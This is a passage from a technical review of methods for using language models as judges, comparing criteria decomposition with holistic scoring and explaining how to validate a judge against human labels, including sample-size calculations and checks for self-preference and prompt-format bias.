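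In the best-of-N tests, PC² gained 19.0 points on RMB and 3.2 on RewardBench 2. Naive scoring should produce ties on both sets, and Lail and Markham's judge tied for the top score on 20% of RewardBench 2 queries when it scored each response once. If PC² succeeded mostly by removing ties, it should have gained more than 3.2 points on RewardBench 2. Either ties did little to lower naive scoring's accuracy there, or PC² lost some accuracy on responses that naive scoring had already told apart. The small gain also fits the earlier results in which criteria did little for correctness.

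### One rubric, whole or split into parts

The closest published test of the missing control is by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND. They started with rubrics written by people and compared five ways of having a model apply them to one response at a time:

- **Single rubric.** The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade.
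- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more structured, and the judge then gives one grade.
- **List of items.** The judge marks each required item as present or absent in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
- **Criteria decomposition.** OpenAI's o4-mini splits the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria. An optimiser sets the weights using 85 synthetic graded examples, and a person reviews the result.
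- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy searches for a better wording of the grading prompt, also using synthetic examples.

Five judge models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku but no reasoning LLMs, graded four kinds of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 48 long answers about biology, the logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The single rubric was the most accurate method overall, and criteria decomposition was consistently less accurate than the simpler methods. The list of items sometimes worked well with small models or when the list was long, but it had no consistent advantage.

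A stronger judge model cut the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judges that used the same single-rubric prompts. This is the report's headline figure, and it measures the benefit of a better judge, not of using a single rubric. The evidence against decomposition is the separate ranking of the five methods.

That ranking is evidence against scoring criteria separately, because both methods start from the same human rubric. It is weaker evidence against PC². The decomposed rubric for the essays covers the whole set instead of one query, and its weights depend on synthetic examples that may not resemble real ones. Dev and colleagues also measure the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, whereas preference accuracy depends only on order. Suppose experts give three essays 4, 5 and 6. A judge that gives them 4, 5 and 5 is off by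 a third of a point on average but can't separate the best two, while a judge that gives them 2, 3 and 4 is off by two points but ranks them perfectly. A decomposed judge that is too strict throughout would therefore do badly in this study and well on SCAN-HPD.

The way the essays were marked may also favour the single rubric. The markers gave each essay one holistic grade from 1 to 6, and the single-rubric judge also gives one overall grade.

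### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A judge can also decompose the response itself by listing its claims, checking each one against a reference answer, and basing its verdict on the results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares this method with giving a single overall verdict and with decomposing the reference answer instead.

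Suppose the question is which countries border Austria, and a response correctly names four of the eight. If a judge splits the response into claims, all four are true, and it may well rate the answer fully supported. Splitting the reference into eight requirements instead reveals the four missing countries, so the judge rates the answer partly supported.

Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and labelled the response supported, partly supported or unsupported. Three sets of questions supplied 400 responses each:

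- ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer must cover several readings. Half of the responses were copies of the reference, and half covered only the first part of it.
- QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and Zhang shortened half of the responses in the same way.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. Half of the responses repeated one.

The table gives the range of accuracies, in per cent, for the three judges tested with every method (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite).

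| Questions | Split the response | One overall verdict | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 55.0–77.8 | 69.8–85.0 | 86.8–97.5 | 75.5–90.0 |
| QAMPARI | 92.8–97.5 | 99.3–99.8 | 99.5–99.8 | 98.3–99.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 96.3–97.8 | 93.0–97.0 | 95.5–98.5 | 96.8–98.0 |

On ASQA, giving an overall verdict beat splitting the response into claims by 7.3 to 15.5 points for all four judges that tried both methods, and it used fewer tokens. Checking the response claim by claim doesn't give the judge a list of what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the response, but 87% when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, splitting the response beat the overall verdict by 0.5 to 3.3 points, although the lead was clear for only two judges. A repeated misconception is an error in what the response says, so checking the response's claims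 is enough to find it.

The overall-verdict prompt mentioned completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the response didn't. When Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt on a sample of 50 ASQA responses, Opus stayed at 78%, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the overall prompt. The difference in wording therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap.

A PC² rubric lists what a good response should contain before the judge reads the candidate, so it is much closer to splitting the reference than to the most common way of splitting. In this study, splitting the reference beat the overall verdict on ASQA by 12.5 to 21.3 points and used 28–29% more tokens. The most common way of splitting lost to the overall verdict on two of three sets, but because it is less like a PC² rubric, those losses are not strong evidence against criteria decomposition.

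The size of that win depends on the labels. Zhang created the incomplete ASQA answers by leaving out half of the reference, which is exactly what splitting the reference checks for. When Zhang personally labelled 60 of the responses, nine ASQA answers moved from partly supported to supported. One of them gave the date the United States ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. With the new labels, splitting the response came first for all three judges and splitting the reference came last. The margins were only a few responses and there was one annotator, but the direction makes sense, because a list of requirements helps when every item is required and otherwise fails good answers for leaving out extras.

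### Criteria taken from an expert's answer

The largest reported benefit of decomposition comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, introduced DeCE, a method that grades a response against an expert's gold answer in two ways. Recall is the share of the required points in the gold answer that the response covers. Precision is the share of the response's own claims that the gold answer supports. If P is precision and R is recall, the combined score is

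F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight. A response with P = 0.5 and R = 1 scores 0.83, while one with P = 1 and R = 0.5 scores 0.56.

Four experts in US law checked 100 responses, which five models wrote in answer to 20 questions. DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' F2 scores. The correlation was only 0.35 for a pointwise judge that rated each response from 0 to 4, although it used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also saw the gold answer. So the legal knowledge in the gold answer can't by itself explain DeCE's advantage.

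Several features of the test favour DeCE. The experts' F2 combines their own judgments of precision and recall, so it has the same structure as DeCE's score. A lawyer's overall impression of a response might agree less well with DeCE's score. Experts gave overall grades to 224 GPT-4o responses, and those would have been a fairer target for the pointwise judge. The 0–4 scale is also coarse. The pointwise judge gave top marks to 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 61% of DeepSeek-R1's, and this bunching limits how strongly its scores can correlate with the experts'. Only one expert checked each response, so agreement between lawyers can't be measured.

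The similar structure doesn't fully explain DeCE's lead, because three other methods that also produce precision and recall reached only 0.38 to 0.48. One of them, RAGChecker, compares individual claims with the gold answer but treats them all as equally important. DeCE bases recall only on the points the expert marked as required, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

DeCE also uses a model to extract its criteria from gold answers, which are a much better source than the query. Experts who reviewed all 979 extracted criteria changed about 12%, discarded 0.7% and added 2%. On RubricBench, rubrics that models wrote from the query alone contained only about a quarter to a half of the human criteria. The legal result therefore shows what a judge can do with a nearly complete list of criteria, which a developer without expert answers won't have.

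### Why the results differ by task

These studies seem to disagree about whether decomposition works, but they ask the judge to predict very different labels.

| Test | What the label records | Effect of decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-HPD | Which response most of three people preferred | Query-only criteria add 4 to 6 points |
| RMB, pairs | Which response has more of the features GPT-4 listed | PC² without a baseline adds 12 points |
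| RewardBench 2 | Which response is correct or follows the instruction | Full PC² adds 3 points |
| Dev and colleagues' four sets | The grade that experts gave | Splitting the rubric is worse than using it whole |
| ASQA | Whether half of the reference is missing | Splitting the response loses 7 to 16 points, splitting the reference gains 13 to 21 |
| TruthfulQA | Whether the response repeats a misconception | Splitting the response gains 0.5 to 3 points |
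| Legal questions | Experts' ratings of precision and recall | Correlation of 0.78, against 0.35 for one score |

Decomposition adds the most accuracy where the label itself depends on a list of separate points, as it does for RMB, ASQA and the legal questions. The judge then repeats the procedure that produced the label, whereas a judge giving a single score has to do the same counting without writing anything down. Human preferences depend less strictly on such lists. Someone choosing between two packing lists may notice that one leaves out nappies, but may also just like the friendlier one, and no set of requirements will predict that very well.

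Decomposition adds little accuracy when the quality of a response depends on one fact. If a response has to give the right value of an integral, the rubric's most important criterion is "the value is correct", and the judge still has to work out the integral to apply it. Adding nine criteria about clear steps and good notation can make the judge less accurate, because a wrong answer can earn points on them.

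The source of the criteria matters as much as the type of label. A lawyer's list of required points, or a reference answer that defines the label, contains nearly everything the judge needs to check. A model that writes criteria from the query alone often misses the deciding one, though comparing several answers helps it recover some of what it missed. This would explain why direct decomposition contributes only a quarter to a third of PC²'s gain, while splitting a complete reference into criteria can add 20 points by itself.

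## Testing a judge on your own human labels

Full PC² beat naive scoring by 22 points on the human-labelled pairs in the Feedbacker version but by only 3 on RewardBench 2, so published gains don't reliably predict the gain in a new application. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method can run it on pairs of responses from that application and compare its choices with human labels.

### Start with responses from the intended use

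A good rubric does not guarantee good grading on unfamiliar material. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judge models graded 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems. The judges had the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with points for each step, and they reasoned through the student's work before scoring it. They also graded 224 answers to the same problems by language models playing students. Human experts graded both sets. The figures are percentages of answers.

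| Judge | Exact score, students | Exact score, models | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 67.6 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 51.6 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

The rubric was clear enough for people. A second human grader matched the first one's score on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and was never off by two points. Gemini was off by at least two points on 64 answers. In 26 of those, the main problem was that it misjudged the severity of an error, often giving partial credit that the rubric didn't allow after a miscalculation. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

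Better prompts didn't help much. Adding a verification step lowered Gemini's exact matches to 35.3%, and a vote among several agents raised them only to 38.8%. Two worked grading examples from the same problem left both Gemini and Qwen below 40%. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a tidy standard style, but 64 were still misgraded by at least two points.

The test covered only fourteen problems, and exact scores matter less when the judge only has to rank two answers. The model-written answers may also have been easier to grade for some other reason, such as more of them being entirely right. But a tutoring company that tested these judges only on model-written answers would have expected far better grading than its students would get.

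The pairs should also be about as hard as the real decisions. A team choosing between two versions of the same model needs pairs from those versions, because an obviously bad answer in each pair would inflate the judge's measured accuracy. The team should set aside the final test pairs before anyone adjusts the judge's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that evaluation tools rarely separate the data for tuning a judge from the data for validating it.

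### Several labels per pair

At least three people should label each pair independently, with the majority choice as the final label. Their agreement shows how much accuracy a judge can reasonably reach, but the raw agreement rate is not itself the ceiling. Suppose each person picks the generally preferred response 85% of the time, independently of the others. Then:

- Two people agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the pairs.
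- The majority of three is right on 93.9%.
- A fourth person matches that majority on 80.7%.

A judge with 78% accuracy would therefore beat the 74.5% agreement rate but still be less reliable than one more human. Because real pairs vary in difficulty, it is better to measure the additional human's accuracy than to calculate it. A fourth vote on about 100 random pairs gives a rough estimate.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a formal test of whether a judge can replace one human labeller. An earlier version by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, required the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. The new test only needs at least three labels per item, from anyone:

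1. Draw a random sample of the items with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the labels with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
3. Replace one label per item with the judge's and calculate α again.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, human disagreement (1 − α) grows by less than a tenth.

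If α among people is 0.40, for example, α with the judge on the panel has to stay above 0.34. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompts for each judge. The task affected the results most. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but the researchers advise against it when α among people is below 0.2, because the labels then have too little in common. A pass supports using the judge at all, but it doesn't show whether PC² is better than a simpler prompt.

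Labels from a second language model can't replace human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven of their datasets with graded criteria. On the learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect).

### Five variants on the same pairs

The same judge model should score every pair in five ways, with the same saved rubrics wherever a variant uses criteria:

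| Variant | Criteria in the prompt | Baseline answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | No | One overall score |
| Naive with baseline | No | Yes | One overall score |
| Criteria as guidance | Yes | No | One overall score |
| Separate scores | Yes | No | Weighted sum |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Weighted sum |

Four comparisons answer most of the practical questions. Comparing naive scoring with criteria as guidance shows how much it helps to tell the judge what to look for. Comparing criteria as guidance with separate scores shows how much it helps to split the judgment, which neither PC² paper measures. Comparing separate scores with the full method shows what the baseline adds. Comparing the full method with naive scoring plus a baseline shows whether the rubrics are still worth using when the judge can already see another answer.

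The developer should write down the tie rule before the first run. A sensible choice is to give ties half credit and report the tie rate for each variant. Other rules give figures that look similar but aren't comparable. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) counts only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves out many of the hardest pairs. Averaging three runs for each overall score would also make the comparison with weighted sums fairer, since single overall scores tie more often.

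A trivial judge, such as one that always picks the longer response, is a useful sixth entry. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer was right 68.1% of the time. The LLM judges scored between 65.0% and 71.6%, and none differed significantly from that rule.

Accuracy by domain can show that a baseline helps with code and hurts roleplay, as it did in the Feedbacker version, but these breakdowns are imprecise. If 940 pairs are split evenly over six domains, and two variants differ in correctness on 30% of pairs, the 95% margin of error on their difference in accuracy is almost 9 points in each domain. A surprising result in one domain is a reason to collect more pairs there.

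### How many pairs to collect

The paired test needs enough discordant pairs, meaning pairs that one variant gets right and the other gets wrong. Let D be the discordant share and d the gain to detect. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the required number of pairs is

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

With D = 0.30 and d = 0.05, n is about 940. The table gives other cases, assuming no ties and one pair per query.

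| Discordant share | Pairs for a 3-point gain | For a 5-point gain | For a 10-point gain | Smallest gain 200 pairs can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 155 | 8.8 points |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 | 235 | 10.8 points |
| 40% | 3,490 | 1,250 | 310 | 12.5 points |

A test on 200 pairs can therefore confirm a large gain. If the full method is 12.7 points better than naive scoring, as in the SCAN version, and 30% of pairs are discordant, the test will detect the gain about nine times in ten. It will detect a true 5-point gain only one time in four. An observed 5-point gain could be 35 wins against 25, which has a p-value of about 0.2. With the same 60 discordant pairs, significance would take at least 38 wins against 22, an 8-point gain, so any significant gain would overstate a true gain of 5 points.

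Labels are most of the expense. At three votes each, 940 pairs need 2,820 votes, or 94 hours of work at two minutes a vote. But pairs on which two variants pick the same response don't affect the difference in their accuracy, so a developer can run both variants first and collect labels only where they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, that cuts the number to label from 940 to about 280. Estimating each variant's accuracy and the human ceiling still requires labels on a random sample of the remaining pairs.

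*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared prompts for five judges on the same 400 human-labelled pairs, with a reported smallest detectable effect of 4 to 5 points. By the formula above, this requires that only 8% to 13% of pairs be discordant. Small changes to a prompt may alter that few verdicts, but PC² probably alters more. Soumik also corrected for running 20 comparisons, after which three of five apparently significant gains remained significant. For the four comparisons above, the simplest such correction raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gain from 940 to about 1,340.

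Standard sample-size calculators can mislead here. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that formulas for independent samples gave a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test needed on a public leaderboard. Multiplying a calculator's output by one minus the correlation, a common shortcut, can give too few. In an example where the correct sample size is 1,028, applying this shortcut to the output of three popular tools gives 515. Because pairs from the same query aren't independent, it is safest to plan by the number of queries.

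The version of McNemar's test also matters a little. The plain test and its "mid-p" variant have similar power, but the exact conditional test and the continuity-corrected test need noticeably more pairs to reach the same power, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*.

### Judges that favour their own models

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear criteria stop a judge from favouring its own answers. They had 12 models both write and judge responses on three benchmarks. A program can check every criterion in two of them: the 541 prompts of IFEval, with instructions such as "no commas", and 177 coding problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests as criteria. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more subjective criteria, for which they used the majority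 vote of five large judges as the reference.

For each judge, the researchers took the criteria that a response failed and counted how often the judge marked them as met. They then calculated

self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own responses / average error rate on unrelated models' responses

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for six of the larger judges:

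| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The ratio of 20 is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all LiveCodeBench verdicts and the ratio compares one small error rate with a much smaller one. Part of the ratio may also arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but among responses of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. On IFEval, only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B had ratios clearly above 1.

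The effect on a leaderboard can be large. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 on HealthBench, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The reference was other models' votes, not a doctor's judgment, although excluding the judge's own model family from the vote raised GPT-5's ratio further, to about 1.7.

On IFEval, self-preference was lower with scoring by criteria than with pairwise judging, but about the same as with a single overall score, so you can't rely on PC² to remove it. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. A majority vote of judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench responses from 20.15 to 4.18, but the reductions on IFEval were too small to be clear.

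Judges often favour their own responses and those of models in the same family, so the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family with no model in the comparison. A leaderboard where DeepSeek-R1 judges DeepSeek-V3 needs a check. With human labels, a developer can measure how often the judge picks its own family's response when people preferred the other one, and compare that with how often it makes the same mistake for an unrelated model.

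### Details of the scoring prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) changed three details of a 1–5 scoring prompt: the order of the score descriptions, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. Five judges scored responses from four datasets, two of which had human scores. The table gives the judges' rank correlations with the human scores for 2,780 responses in BiGGen Bench when the prompt included no reference answer.

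| Judge | Scores listed 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

Listing the best score first helped all five judges here but only three of the five on the other human-scored set, FLASK. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, but changes of 0.03 or less seem too small to support that. It makes more sense to choose one format using the tuning pairs and keep it, since any later change could shift the scores.

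The reference answer's score mattered much more. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o answer the FLASK queries with responses that deserved scores from 1 to 4, and added each answer to the prompt with its score. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the response they were judging a score similar to the reference's. Correlation with human scores generally rose with the reference's score and was highest when the reference scored 5.

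PC² also shows the judge a baseline, often a middling one, along with its scores. This adds to the earlier concern that those scores could shrink the gaps between candidates. A developer can run the full method once with a middling baseline and once with an excellent one to see which works better on their own pairs.

### Signs that something is wrong

Overall accuracy shows that a judge is failing but not why. The stored scores and explanations usually contain more specific signs:

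| Problem | How it shows in the data | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most responses meet every criterion | Totals pile up near the maximum, but people still prefer one response | Split the easy criteria or add harder ones |
| The total contradicts the explanation | The judge describes a serious fault and still gives a 3, or adds up the scores wrongly | Add up the scores in code and audit a sample of explanations |
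| The judge ignores a criterion | Reversing the criterion leaves the score unchanged | Reword it, score it in a separate call or change the judge |
| A new rubric reverses the verdict | The winner changes when the model writes the rubric again | Average over several rubrics, or check one by hand and keep it |
| A fixed rubric stops separating newer models | The best models bunch together while older ones stay apart | Write new rubrics from stronger answers and rescore every model |

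*RuACT* (2026) takes criteria that every response meets and splits them into finer ones. On new responses, this raised the average contrast between scores from 0.053 to 0.365. Splitting works only if the responses really differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a redesigned rubric widened the gap between two models at roleplay from 26% to 30% of the scale, but in another domain the models behaved alike and a new rubric couldn't separate them. Human labels help to tell the two cases apart, because if people are also evenly split between the responses, there may be no difference to find.

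A judge can give a score that its explanation doesn't support. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes an audit prompt for this problem. A second model reads the criterion, the explanation and the score, and marks the score as inconsistent if the explanation contradicts it or is too vague to justify it. This model doesn't check whether the explanation is true, so a person still needs to read some of the explanations.

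A judge can also write a plausible explanation without applying the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped, but it stayed the same in 83.2% of cases with Gemma's responses and 67.8% with Llama's. You can run a quick version of this test by reversing 50 criteria from your own rubrics.

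A judge's verdict can change when the rubric for a query is regenerated. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) generated six rubrics with Claude Opus 4.8 for each of 45 difficult test settings, and the verdict varied between rubrics in 27 settings. To measure this on preference pairs, a developer can generate three rubrics for each of 50 queries and count how often the winner changes. Scoring the same responses twice with one rubric shows how much of this variation comes from the judge's own inconsistency.

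Chen and colleagues point out that pass-fail criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones. Rubricon tries to build rubrics that can still measure improvement as models get better. A model writes an answer that meets every existing criterion, a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists what is still missing, and those omissions become new criteria. The method also compares how often a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, and deletes any criterion where the weaker model's rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. This rule needs some care because it can delete a valid criterion when the stronger model has a real fault that the weaker one lacks.

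### Using the judge after the test

A judge that agrees closely with people can still lead to false findings if its scores are used as if they were human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many agreement measures. This is probably because a small, consistent bias towards one model stands out more when there is less noise.

A set of human labels can be used to correct a judge's later results through a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge prefers a new model to the old one on 58% of 5,000 pairs. People have also labelled 400 of those pairs, and on these the judge prefers the new model 60% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge is 5 points too favourable, so the corrected figure is 58 − 5 = 53%. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the labelled pairs, the 95% margin is about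 4 points, so the new model's lead is uncertain. Without the correction, the result would have appeared to be 58% with a margin of only 1.4 points.

Arawjo suggests that the correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. For a judge that picks between two responses, with each side preferred about equally often, the correlation is twice the accuracy minus one, so the two thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. Of the four judges in the SCAN version, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet (74.5%) clearly passes the lower threshold with full PC², and GPT-4.1 (72.0%) is roughly at it. A developer with a similar result would learn more about small differences between models by paying for more human labels than by running the judge on more pairs.
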